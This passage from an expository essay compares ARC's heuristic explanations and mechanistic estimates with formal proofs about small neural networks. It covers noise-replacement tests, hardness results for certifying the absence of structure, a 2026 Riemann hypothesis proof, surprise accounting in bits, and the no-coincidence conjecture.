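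Wu's estimates are clearly closer to the truth than the proofs' bounds. For models that read ten numbers, the cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 91.4 percent when the true accuracy is about 99.9 percent, a shortfall of more than 8 points. Wu's estimate for his trained model missed by 0.002 points. The models and measures differ somewhat, but not enough to explain such a large gap. However, the proof never overstates accuracy, whereas Wu's estimates for the damaged models tended to be too optimistic.

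Whether the estimator is also faster isn't clear from the draft. If n is the number of possible values, k the number of values in an input and b the number of bins, Wu's running time grows in proportion to

n³ + n² · log k · b² · log b,

while the cubic proof's grows in proportion to n³k². The first term in Wu's formula comes from multiplying the matrices, and he assumes that their inner dimension grows along with n. The estimator should therefore have an advantage on long inputs. But a formula of this kind leaves out constant factors, and Wu does not count the operations. He reports only that an estimate takes about three seconds on his computer. Gross and colleagues put the cubic proof for ten numbers at 2²⁸ operations, or about 270 million, which need not take any longer than that.

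It might be fairer to compare the estimator with the sub-cubic proofs, whose running time grows with n in much the same way. The best of them guarantees only 67.4 percent for ten numbers. Presuming independence seems to have made the answer much more accurate without making the calculation much shorter.

Sampling does better than either here. Wu measured each damaged model's soft accuracy on 10,000 inputs, which gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point, well below the estimator's average error of 2.5 points. One run of a model this small takes a few tens of thousands of multiplications, so an ordinary laptop could probably finish all 10,000 runs in about a second. The estimator had therefore not yet met ARC's own standard of competing with sampling, though this isn't a serious objection to a first attempt.

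Wu also left open whether his explanation scores well on ARC's measure of surprise, which counts in bits what an explanation assumes plus what it leaves unexplained. The total should be no more than roughly the number of weights in the model, about 8,500 here. Wu had not calculated the total, but he strongly suspected that it would exceed this limit. He also did not have a version that makes an estimate for a single input, which he wanted for experiments on detecting anomalies.

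### Replacing the leftover with random noise

The presumption of independence could save much more work if it applied to the noise left in the four attention matrices after removing their strongest patterns, because an estimator could then skip the multiplication. In the model that reads four numbers, the entries of this noise nearly follow a bell curve, but they might also contain unrecognised structure, which could make the estimate wrong.

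Gross and colleagues tested this in an appendix by replacing the leftover with random numbers. They did this 100 times by shuffling the existing entries and 100 times by drawing new ones from a normal distribution. Each time, they multiplied the four matrices and measured the largest difference between two entries in the same row, as they had for the real leftover.

Both methods gave an average of 1.31, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14. The real value is just under 1.85, about four standard deviations higher. So the leftover has some structure, even though its individual entries look random. Its errors tend to be larger where the numbers are larger. Gross and colleagues suspect this comes from the training data. When the largest number in an input is high, the next largest is usually further below it, so the model can tolerate more error in the attention scores.

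They ran this test on only one model. That model doesn't seem unusual, since the real value averages 1.99 across all 151 models, but the random values could be higher for the other models.

An estimator that presumed independence would put the largest difference at 1.31 instead of 1.85, about 30 percent too low. This error would hardly matter for the model's accuracy, because the model easily tolerates a leftover of either size. Although the presumption is false, the estimate would be closer to the true value than the tightest proven bound that avoided the full multiplication, which was three times too high.

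The same mistake could be serious for a rare failure. A model might fail only if this difference reaches 1.85. If the random values followed a bell curve, fewer than one in ten thousand would be that large, so an estimator would assign the failure a very low probability. But this model's weights are fixed, so the difference is present every time it runs. Gross and colleagues also found the discrepancy by calculating the full product, which the presumption was supposed to make unnecessary.

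### Structure that looks like noise

Before Yip and colleagues published their study of modular addition, Gross described some very preliminary evidence from networks that do that task. When the researchers replaced the explanations' leftovers with random noise, the results worsened steeply as the explanations became more compact, much as the proved bounds do. Only a narrow range of explanations seemed to have a structureless leftover that the researchers could not prove was structureless. Gross gave no figures, and the appendix covers only the model that picks the largest number, so readers can use it to confirm the four standard deviations but not this finding.

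If the finding holds up, it considerably weakens the case for heuristic explanations. Presuming that the leftover cancels saves work, but the answer is accurate only if the leftover is noise. If most leftovers contain structure that matters, someone has to find that structure to get either a proof or an accurate estimate. A heuristic explanation would then save work only within the narrow band.

Yip and colleagues give a good example of how a small leftover can matter. Their networks represent numbers by waves, and for most neurons in the main model the strongest wave accounts for more than 96 percent of the variation in the input. It would be natural to treat the rest as noise. For two inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the strongest waves alone would give c a score proportional to

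|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs. For some pairs it is close to zero, so for those pairs this frequency barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. This formula accounts for only 86 percent of the variation in the model's scores. A formula without the first factor accounts for 98 percent, although the strongest waves don't explain why that factor should disappear.

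In most neurons, the second-strongest wave, which is part of the leftover, has exactly twice the frequency of the strongest one, and its offset is about twice the strongest wave's offset plus half a turn. Together, these weak waves add a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)). When the first factor of the main formula is zero, cos(k(a − b)) is −1, so the new term favours the right answer most strongly where the main mechanism fails. If the offsets were random, the weak waves would mostly cancel.

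The network would still work without this correction, so an estimate that ignored it might still get the accuracy right, but would get wrong how far the right answer is ahead on the difficult pairs. Yip and colleagues also looked at weaker waves, and found a similar relation for the third-strongest in one case and no pattern for the fourth-strongest. The fourth-strongest wave would be a reasonable place to start presuming independence, but only because they had already checked the stronger ones.

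### Worst-case, random and resampled replacement

Proofs, noise tests and resampling all replace the unexplained part of a model with something else. Resampling replaces the unexplained activations with those from a run on another randomly chosen input. Causal scrubbing, a common way to test explanations in interpretability research, works by resampling.

| Replacement | What it keeps of the unexplained part | What good performance afterwards means |
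|---|---|---|
| Worst-case values | Limits on its size | The unexplained part cannot push performance below the bound |
| Random values | The typical size of its entries | The arrangement of the entries probably doesn't matter |
| Values from another input | Patterns that do not depend on the current input | Its response to the current input probably doesn't matter |

Random and resampled replacement can give different results. Suppose the unexplained part of a model adds 5 points to one answer on every input. Resampling keeps those 5 points, because the value taken from another input includes them too, but random values centred on zero would remove them. Resampling could therefore make an explanation look complete when it has missed a constant effect, which random replacement would reveal if the effect matters.

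Random values have a different weakness when they replace activations, because real activations have a lot of structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines what remains unexplained when an additional network describes a language model's activations as sums of a few learned features. When the researchers tested their analysis on artificial activations, sums of random vectors worked less well than sums of the learned features, possibly because the random vectors lacked the features' structure. A language model may perform badly after random replacement just because it has never encountered such activations, not because the original ones contained important information.

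If a model still performs well with random weights in place of its leftover, developers could use it instead of the original. Training could not have hidden anything in the new weights, since they come from a random number generator. But developers would normally measure the model's performance on sampled inputs, as they would after resampling, and neither test would be likely to detect a leftover that matters on only one input in a billion. Of the three methods, only worst-case replacement covers such inputs.

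## Theory: why it is expensive to prove that structure is absent

The shortest proofs about the small transformers gave weak bounds because no short argument could show that small errors cancel. ARC sees this as one example of the general difficulty of proving a lack of structure. For example, each digit seems to make up a tenth of the digits of π, as it would if they were random, but in 2024 ARC considered a proof out of reach. Another example is cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data so thoroughly that the results look random.

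These examples are only suggestive, since there might be a short proof that nobody has found. For some other problems, mathematicians have shown that every proof of a certain kind must be long.

### Random formulas with no solution

Take a logical formula with n variables, each of which is either true or false. The formula consists of m clauses, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and a solution has to satisfy all of them. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways to set its three variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. There are 2ⁿ assignments. If someone draws the clauses at random, the expected number of solutions is therefore

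2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ.

This falls below one when there are more than about 5.2 clauses per variable. For 100 variables and 600 clauses, it is about 0.00002.

The probability of having any solution can't exceed the expected number of solutions, so this arithmetic proves that at most about one in 50,000 such formulas has one. Any particular formula could still be an exception. Anyone can create an exception by choosing a secret assignment and then drawing only clauses that it satisfies. The estimate stays the same, because it depends only on n and m. Checking the secret assignment against the 600 clauses shows that the estimate is wrong for this formula, but someone who doesn't know the secret might have to search through 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

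A proof that there is no solution has to cover all of those assignments. The resolution proof system does this by combining clauses until it reaches a contradiction. For example, it derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x, or z". The search that most solvers carry out corresponds to a resolution proof. If the number of clauses per variable is fixed and high enough, almost every random formula has no solution, but Chvátal and Szemerédi (1988) proved in *Many hard examples for resolution* that the shortest resolution proof of this grows exponentially with n.

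This theorem covers only resolution, a proof system with known weaknesses. Resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one pigeon each, while systems that can count have short proofs of this. A stronger system might also have short proofs that random formulas are unsolvable. In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesised more broadly that no efficient method can recognise most of these formulas as unsolvable without sometimes mislabelling a solvable one.

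The one-line estimate, though, is correct only as an average over formulas. It can be badly wrong for a typical formula, and the calculation doesn't show when this happens. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet nearly all such formulas have none. (In computer experiments, solutions disappear at about 4.27 clauses per variable.) The average is so high because a small fraction of formulas have enormous numbers of solutions.

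### Vectors that barely overlap

In his AXRP interview, Gross gives an example closer to neural networks. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is zero if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

Suppose we draw 2,048 random directions in 1,024 dimensions. A typical overlap between two of them is about 1/32, or 0.03, and the largest is about 0.16. We can predict both figures without looking at the directions. The obvious way to prove that a given list contains no large overlap is to compute all 2.1 million dot products, which takes about two billion multiplications, a thousand times the number of coordinates in the list. Gross said in 2025 that proving this faster for randomly chosen directions would effectively require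 solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

A modern computer can easily do two billion multiplications, and Gross agrees that multiplying out matrices isn't that bad even in large networks. A proof takes much more computation when there are non-linear steps such as ReLU between the matrices, because it has to cover all the ways these steps could interact.

Checking also becomes much harder when we care about more than two directions at a time. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2016), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, study the restricted isometry property, which matters for recovering a signal from a small number of measurements. A matrix X with n rows and p columns has this property if any k of its columns are close to orthogonal as a group. More exactly, for every vector u of length one with at most k non-zero entries,

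1 − θ ≤ ‖Xu‖² ≤ 1 + θ,

where θ is the tolerance. With 1,000 columns and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups to check.

A random matrix almost always has the property once n is larger than about k log(p)/θ². We can prove that a particular matrix has it by computing the overlaps of all pairs of columns and assuming they combine in the worst possible way. This takes a reasonable amount of time, but it only works once n is around k² log(p)/θ². The extra factor of k arises because, in the worst case, k overlaps add up to about √k times more than they typically would with random signs. Each overlap shrinks like 1/√n, so offsetting this factor of √k takes k times as many rows.

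Wang and colleagues argue that no efficient method does much better. They define a certifier as a procedure that never approves a matrix without the property and approves at least two thirds of random matrices. Their proof starts from a problem about random graphs, which are made by taking a large number of points and flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to link them. The problem is to detect whether such a graph contains a small hidden group with unusually many links among its members. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can do this if the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points.

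Wang and colleagues turn each graph into a matrix. A purely random graph gives a random matrix, which the certifier will usually accept. If the graph hides a dense group, the matrix very probably lacks the property, so the certifier has to reject it. An efficient certifier would therefore detect hidden groups, so if detecting them is infeasible, certification is also infeasible whenever n grows more slowly than roughly k².

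The result depends on the assumption about hidden groups, which was unproved when Wang and colleagues wrote. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. The theorem covers only particular sequences of matrix sizes in which the tolerance θ shrinks as the matrices grow, so it doesn't settle what happens when θ stays fixed. It concerns the computation needed to find evidence as well as check it, because a certifier receives only the matrix. The theorem therefore allows for a short proof that is quick to check but infeasible to find. Chvátal and Szemerédi instead studied the length of resolution proofs, which stay long even if someone supplies them.

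A heuristic estimator that presumes the matrix is random would give the same answer whether or not the matrix contained a hidden group. If it does contain one, the answer could be wrong, and if the hardness assumption holds, no efficient search would reliably reveal the mistake. A heuristic explanation doesn't require anyone to certify that the matrix has no hidden structure, but that structure is just as hard to detect. Whether training produces structure this well hidden is a separate question.

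### The Riemann hypothesis

One famous problem now has both a one-line estimate and a full proof. ARC illustrates mechanistic estimates with the Liouville function λ(i), which equals +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. If we treat the signs as random, the sum of the first N of them should be around √N in size. For N = 2³⁰, about a billion, that is roughly 33,000, so the two signs should be almost equally common.

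The signs aren't random. Since λ(ab) = λ(a)λ(b), the signs of the primes determine all the others. The sum also tends to be negative, whereas random signs would give positive sums about as often as negative ones. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that the sum is never positive for N above 1. This holds for every such N up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, implies that this structure hardly affects the size of the sum. It is equivalent to the claim that the sum grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε) for any ε above zero, which is essentially the growth we would expect if the signs were random. Before November 2026, mathematicians couldn't prove even the weaker bound of N^0.999.

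ARC wrote its text before the proof and treated the hypothesis as unproven. It also said that the lack of correlation between different signs would follow from the hypothesis, which is too strong a claim. The hypothesis limits the size of the sum, which is all the estimate needs, but it doesn't imply that λ(i) and λ(i + 1) are unrelated.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite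 the proof in about 76,000 lines, and the new version also passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

So assuming that the signs behave randomly gave the right size for the sum long before anyone proved it. That is encouraging for heuristic estimates, but it is a single case, and people are more likely to remember heuristic predictions that turned out to be right.

The length of a first proof is poor evidence of how short a proof can be. Anthropic shortened this one by a factor of about two hundred in five days, so comparing one line with 17 million does not show that proof takes 17 million times as much work. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), the final argument took up only 6.6 percent of the original, and the rest built the tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library had lacked. Deleting unused code would have saved at most about 8 percent, so nearly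 all of the reduction came from rewriting.

Line count is also a poor measure of how long a proof takes to check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one program checked the original in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, while another took less than four minutes on 64.

A fairer comparison is with a project that finished shortly before the proof and used Lean to confirm the Riemann hypothesis case by case up to a height of 10⁸, or roughly the first 250 million cases. According to the project's announcement, quoted by Mastodon user TheHigherGeometer (2026), this took 66 million lines of code, excluding documentation and blank lines, and more than 240,000 processor hours. The short version of the general proof covers infinitely many cases with less than 1/800 of the code, and Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer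 can build it in one or two hours. The difference resembles the one between brute force and the cubic proof for the small transformer, but is far larger.

Most of the effort behind the general proof went into finding it, which took 167 years. Claude's contribution suggests that AI could make proofs much easier to find, including proofs about neural networks. But AI can't find a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists, so the lower bound for resolution applies to AI too.

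The Liouville signs also differ from noise in a network's weights because they come from a simple rule, and the proof shows how that rule makes them cancel. The clauses of a random formula have no such rule, and Gross and colleagues suspect that the same is often true of the noise in a network. This example therefore shows that cancellation can have a proof when there is a deep reason for it, which may not help when there isn't one. Mathematicians also had to prove the cancellation only once, whereas every newly trained network has different weights.

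Having a proof also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of several AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. If AI systems produced proofs about networks, developers could likewise trust a bound long before anyone could explain why it holds.

### Changing the network so that proofs work

The hardness results apply to formulas and matrices that we can't change, whereas developers can change a network. Gross's case for keeping proof largely depends on this difference.

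Some of the noise in a network has no function, and Gross was advising projects that try to remove it with further training. Removing it probably wouldn't hurt the small transformer's performance, since Gross thinks the model performs better when only the strongest pattern in its attention table is left. Removing apparent noise is riskier when the network uses it, as networks that do modular addition use their weaker waves.

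Other noise comes from features that matter elsewhere in the network, so training can't simply remove it. Gross suggests handling this noise by arranging the features systematically instead of randomly. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, we can take the 1,024 directions along the axes and add another 1,024 whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32, with the signs in a known pattern that makes these directions orthogonal to one another. The size of the overlap between any direction from one set and any direction from the other is exactly 1/32, or about 0.03. This is much smaller than the 0.16 we would expect from random directions, and we can prove it from the pattern without computing all the dot products.

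The restricted isometry property is harder to guarantee for larger groups of features. For a matrix with n rows and p columns, most systematic constructions that Wang and colleagues describe guarantee it only for groups of up to about √n features, and the few exceptions raise this limit only slightly. Random matrices have the property for groups of up to about n/log(p). With 10,000 rows and 20,000 columns, ignoring constant factors, the limits are about 100 features for most systematic constructions and 1,000 for random matrices. A network whose arrangement of features provably has the property might therefore need many more dimensions or need to use fewer features at once.

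Another option is to accept a small chance that the bound is wrong. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Gross for AXRP, suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a matrix product and using them to draw conclusions about the rest. Gross thought this was a great approach but had not worked out the details. One complication is that different paths through a network share some matrices, so it isn't clear whether to treat their errors as independent. A random sample would also tend to miss a single very large entry.

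A standard trick estimates the combined size of all the entries at once. We fill a vector with random numbers from a bell curve, multiply it by each matrix in turn, and square the length of the result. On average, this squared length equals the sum of the squares of every entry in the full product, whatever the matrices contain. For four matrices of width 1,000, each random vector takes four million multiplications, compared with three billion for the full product. With twenty vectors, the estimate of the square root of this sum is very unlikely to be less than half the true value.

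Using random vectors closes only part of the gap between the worst-case bound and the typical value. If the entries are ±ε with random signs, as in the earlier example, a typical entry of the product is about 32,000ε⁴, while the bound from the entries' sizes alone is a billion ε⁴. Random vectors would lower that bound about sixteenfold, to about 63 million ε⁴, including a safety factor of two. This is still two thousand times the typical value, but the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the weights, because the randomness comes from the test.

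Gross thinks the two approaches could be combined by proving what one can about the structured parts of a network and using heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest. He stresses that this is his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's.

In the same 2025 interview, Gross said he had not yet found any fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. But for deployed models as they are, he doesn't expect useful proofs that do more than run the model and merge a few nearly identical inputs. He would rather fine-tune and simplify the model, work out how it functions, and then have an AI system write a new version that follows the same principles but is easier to prove things about. He thinks this could be worth the considerable cost where the stakes are extremely high.

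ARC considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, and Gross is equally pessimistic about networks that haven't been modified to make proofs easier. They disagree more about whether such modifications can succeed in large networks. The modified network would also have to perform about as well as the original, or developers would be tempted to deploy the original without a proof.

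## Theory: how long a heuristic explanation has to be

The length of a heuristic explanation depends on how much structure there is to describe and whether anyone can describe it compactly. ARC has proposed a way to measure explanations, a conjecture that sufficiently surprising behaviour always has a fairly short explanation, and a more ambitious principle about estimating averages. So far, only special cases have proofs.

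### Counting surprise in bits

ARC grades an explanation by its surprise, measured in bits. An event of probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so one coin landing heads is worth one bit and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation counts the features it includes that could just as easily have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows those features. These correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but the two surprises have the same unit, so we can add them.

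ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each take all eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

Without an explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise. A brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

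The simplest observation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE now accounts for only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, and the 256 TRUEs come to 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND adds one bit, for a total of 107.25.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes fifteen pairs, counting the two inputs to the last gate as one pair. In the eight pairs where the circuit's own inputs enter, exactly one side has a NOT gate. In the other seven, both sides have one or neither does. Pointing this out takes 15 bits.

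The two halves therefore start from opposite values. If an AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other, their outputs are still opposite. If the gates are of the same type, but we don't know which type, their outputs are uncorrelated on average. As far as anyone has noticed, both cases are equally likely, so the correlation halves at each of the three layers, from −1 to −1/8. This raises the probability that the last gate outputs TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. Adding these 15 bits of explanation reduces the remaining surprise by just over 15 bits, to 91.17, for a total of 107.17 bits.

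The last pattern is that AND gates are always paired with OR gates. Including it in the explanation adds seven bits, one for each pair. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A, or not B", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must therefore be TRUE, which leaves no remaining surprise.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
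|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, but the two before it are not. The pattern of NOT gates is essential to the final answer, but adding it barely improves the total at first, so someone looking for quick gains could easily have discarded it.

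We can be fairly sure that 23 bits is the best possible total because we know how ARC made the circuit. ARC chose the top half at random, copied its negation into the bottom half and joined the two with an OR gate, which fixed 23 binary choices. More generally, ARC suggests that if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, that optimisation is its training, which is much harder to measure.

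The saving grows quickly with the number of inputs. For a circuit of the same design with n inputs, where n is a power of two, the total is 2ⁿ bits without an explanation and 3n − 1 bits with the full pattern. With 64 inputs, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ bits compared with 191. The explanation grows with the size of the circuit, while the number of cases grows exponentially. ARC hopes for something similar in neural networks, although it built the structure into this example itself.

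These totals depend on the starting assumptions, such as AND and OR gates being equally likely. Someone who expected mostly OR gates would count fewer bits for the last gate. Surprise accounting therefore lets us compare explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one will be short. It also doesn't count the time needed to find a pattern or calculate with it.

### When a lookup table is good enough

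Some behaviour has no short explanation. Suppose a network has memorised the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A lookup table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. Because the answers are unrelated, no shorter explanation works, and ARC accepts the table as good enough. But if the network is sorting 1,000 numbers into odd and even by their last digit, describing that rule gives a much lower total, so the table is a poor explanation.

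An explanation of a large language model would presumably have to contain a lot of such material. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a commenter asked whether a compressed table of the training data would count as an explanation of a model's good performance. An ARC researcher replied that ARC's best guess at an explanation is a model of the network's activations, which would include regularities such as "Barack" usually being followed by "Obama". These regularities would be learned, just as they are in the network.

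The commenter doubted that this would help much with safety, because most of a language model's performance comes from its knowledge. An explanation could account for nearly all of that performance without showing how the model's many rules of thumb might interact dangerously. This worry is reasonable, particularly for rare outputs, because behaviour on one input in a billion contributes almost nothing to average performance. An explanation of the average could leave that behaviour out and still have a low total surprise.

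### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's belief that good explanations exist comes from an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He asked why people are confident in unproved statements, such as that every digit is equally common in π. If 3 made up 11 percent of the digits instead of 10, it would be an outrageous coincidence, and Gowers proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

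The reason for a pattern can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. For example, among the primes up to a given number, those that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to slightly outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians had a heuristic explanation for this when they could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate can be run backwards, so the circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. For a circuit that reads and outputs 3n bits, P is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

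There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these would have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, we would expect about a million such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'⁰⁰⁰. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, and fewer than 10⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits exist for n = 20. So even if we checked all of them, we would not expect to find one with property P by chance.

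Some circuits do have property P. A circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for some reason, and that the reason is short enough to write down.

More exactly, ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking algorithm that takes a circuit and some advice, meaning a text about the circuit's structure. It has to meet two conditions:

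- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the algorithm accept. The length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit (bounded by a fixed power of it).
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes the algorithm accept.

ARC thinks the advice could probably be much shorter than the conjecture allows, growing only slightly faster than the circuit itself.

The advice is not a proof, because the algorithm may accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ values of those 2n bits end in n zeros, so on average we would expect one of them to produce an output ending in n zeros. The probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The algorithm has to accept the circuits of this kind that have property P, but it may be unable to distinguish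 them from the rest. It can accept every circuit of this kind, since very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

If the 99 percent were 100 percent, the algorithm would never wrongly accept a circuit, and the advice would be a proof. Every circuit with property P would then have a short proof that is quick to check. Because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-complete, that would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, including ARC's researchers, believe is false. The conjecture avoids the need for long proofs by letting the algorithm wrongly accept a small share of circuits.

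### The evidence so far

ARC has proved a similar statement for a simpler problem, about graphs with three groups of n points. In a random graph of this kind, each pair of points from different groups is linked with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the graph has about three million links, which form about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. More than ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC showed that, for large n, every graph with far too many triangles has advice that is no longer than a constant times the number of links and that an algorithm can check in a similarly short time. Random graphs almost never have such advice.

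Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended this result to other polygons and to the permanents of matrices, which are hard to compute. ARC concluded that it could learn little about the general principle from such simple settings, and moved on to circuits.

The evidence for reversible circuits comes only from small experiments. When ARC generated small random circuits with property P, the structure that gave them the property was immediately obvious. Nobody knows whether this would still be true of large circuits, which can have the property in many more ways.

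Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to ARC. One objection in the discussion was that most mathematical facts have no reason behind them. For example, a program might stop after exactly 100 steps, with no explanation except that this is what happens when it runs. ARC replied that such facts aren't surprising enough for the principle to apply. Ten bits can specify 1,024 programs, so something that happens one percent of the time should happen in about ten of them. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than chance predicts, and ARC chose property P because it should never occur by chance in any circuit.

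The commenter was not persuaded and argued that any system of heuristic reasoning will have blind spots, just as any system of proof does. That may be right, but it doesn't show that circuits with property P fall into those blind spots, and nobody in the discussion gave an example of one that does.

The conjecture will be difficult to settle. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that disproving it would also prove P ≠ NP, though the paper's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance.

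*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also shows that, under an additional assumption, the 99 percent can be raised as close to 100 percent as we like, but the proven limits on the advice length and checking time grow very quickly as it approaches 100 percent. An ARC researcher found this version plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the additional assumption. If the advice does have to grow this fast, explanations could be short only if we tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

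### A version for neural networks

ARC cares about circuits because it regards a trained network as a similar coincidence. A trained network performs far better than one with random weights, so some structure should explain why. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) took a step towards stating the conjecture directly for networks.

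For this they needed random networks that behave like random functions, with nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, they showed that this requires an activation function (the non-linear step each neuron applies) whose average output is zero when its input follows a standard bell curve. ReLU doesn't meet this condition because its output is never negative. Two inputs that start out unrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers follow. With tanh, whose positive and negative values balance out, the correlation shrinks towards zero. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU's output has the same effect.

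Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a conjecture about random tanh networks with n inputs, each either −1 or 1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative, but it doesn't seem to be rare. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average there would be one such input. If the outputs are close to independent, about 37 percent of random networks would have none. The checking algorithm would have to accept all of these networks, so it could not reject 99 percent of random networks. The conjecture would need a small repair. For example, it could consider only half of the outputs, which would make the property extremely rare.

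The outputs of random reversible circuits are known to be exponentially close to independent, but for neural networks of reasonable width, Dunbar and Aaronson prove a much weaker limit on how far the outputs can be from independent. They say they are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true.

### The matching sampling principle

The no-coincidence conjecture is about yes-or-no properties, but ARC needs estimates of averages, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. Its matching sampling principle is the corresponding claim about averages. ARC first states it roughly as follows. For every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every possible setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than a constant times the number of weights. Given the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

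- It takes no longer than a constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling would achieve with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic, so it deduces its answer from the structure of the network.

The limit on length is partly practical, since ARC wants to produce the explanation alongside the network during training. ARC also argues that no object should need an explanation much longer than itself, because more structure than that would be another outrageous coincidence. Suppose a network takes a million bits to write down. Each independent yes-or-no pattern in the weights halves the number of networks that fit, so after a million such patterns only one network is left. Any further pattern would have to follow from the others or hold by luck.

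This argument makes the limit plausible, but it doesn't show that an explanation of that length would be useful. The weights are a complete description of the network, and they are exactly as long as the limit allows. The harder claim is that an explanation of the same length can present the structure in a form that makes the average quick to calculate.

ARC illustrates how this could work with a circuit that reads 100 bits. A simple calculation predicts that it outputs 1 50 percent of the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator can't rely on samples like this, so it has to detect the difference another way.

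Different parts of the circuit may share inputs. For example, "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true with probability 1/8, but presuming independence gives 1/16. The explanation can include the fact that they share an input, which lets the estimator correct its answer without running the circuit.

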